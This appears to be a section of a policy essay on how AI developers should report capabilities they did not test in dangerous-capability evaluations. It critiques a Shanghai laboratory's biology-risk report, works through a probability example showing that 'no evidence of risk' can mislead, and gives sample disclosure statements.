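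American developers therefore have a firmer duty to describe their testing than to have outsiders do it. Publishing these descriptions still helps with untested capabilities, because a developer that must describe its assessments will find it harder to leave a gap unmentioned.

### How to report an untested capability

The Shanghai laboratory's report is a good example of disclosure, with one serious flaw. The researchers tested 18 models, all from other developers, and named three biological capabilities that they had not assessed:

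- carrying out biological research autonomously
- working with specialised biological tools
- general biological models that bring many abilities together in one accessible product.

They explained that no standard benchmarks existed for the capabilities they hadn't tested, and warned that these could help attackers in qualitatively different ways. They disclosed that they had put little effort into elicitation, had run no uplift studies and had no access to private question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They concluded that they couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the early-warning line for biology and chemistry.

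The flaw is in the abstract, which states that none of the models crossed a "red line", the laboratory's term for an intolerable level of risk. The evidence supports only the claim that the laboratory's tests didn't show a model crossing one. The list of untested capabilities comes about 40 pages later, where many readers won't see it. A developer should list untested capabilities next to the conclusion they affect.

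"No evidence of risk" is misleading for a similar reason: it can describe a thorough search or no search at all. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test would detect the ability with probability d if it were there. If the test finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8].

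Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If a thorough test that would detect the capability nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If a weak test that would detect it three times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. If nobody runs a test, the chance stays at 20%. A developer could truthfully write "no evidence of risk" in all three cases, so readers need to know what the developer looked for and how hard it looked.

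A developer could instead write something like this:

> We did not test whether this model can plan and run biological experiments using laboratory software. We had no suitable test, and no outside evaluator examined this ability. We cannot tell from our results on written biology questions whether the model has it. We therefore assume that it may. We block requests for this kind of help and do not allow connections to laboratory equipment. We will review this decision by 1 June, or sooner if we fine-tune the model, give it new tools or plan to release its weights.

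Readers learn from this what is unknown, why, what the developer assumed and when the assumption expires. A deployer that relies on someone else's results needs a shorter version:

> We rely on the developer's biological safety tests of the March version of this model. Those tests did not cover the search tool or the private documents we have added, and we have not tested the combination for biological risks.

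A developer that worries that disclosing a gap in its testing would show attackers where to look can limit its public disclosure to the broad capability. A harder problem is that a developer that discloses its gaps looks worse than a competitor that omits them. This is a good argument for a law requiring every developer to report each capability on a standard list as "tested", "tested by others" or "not tested".
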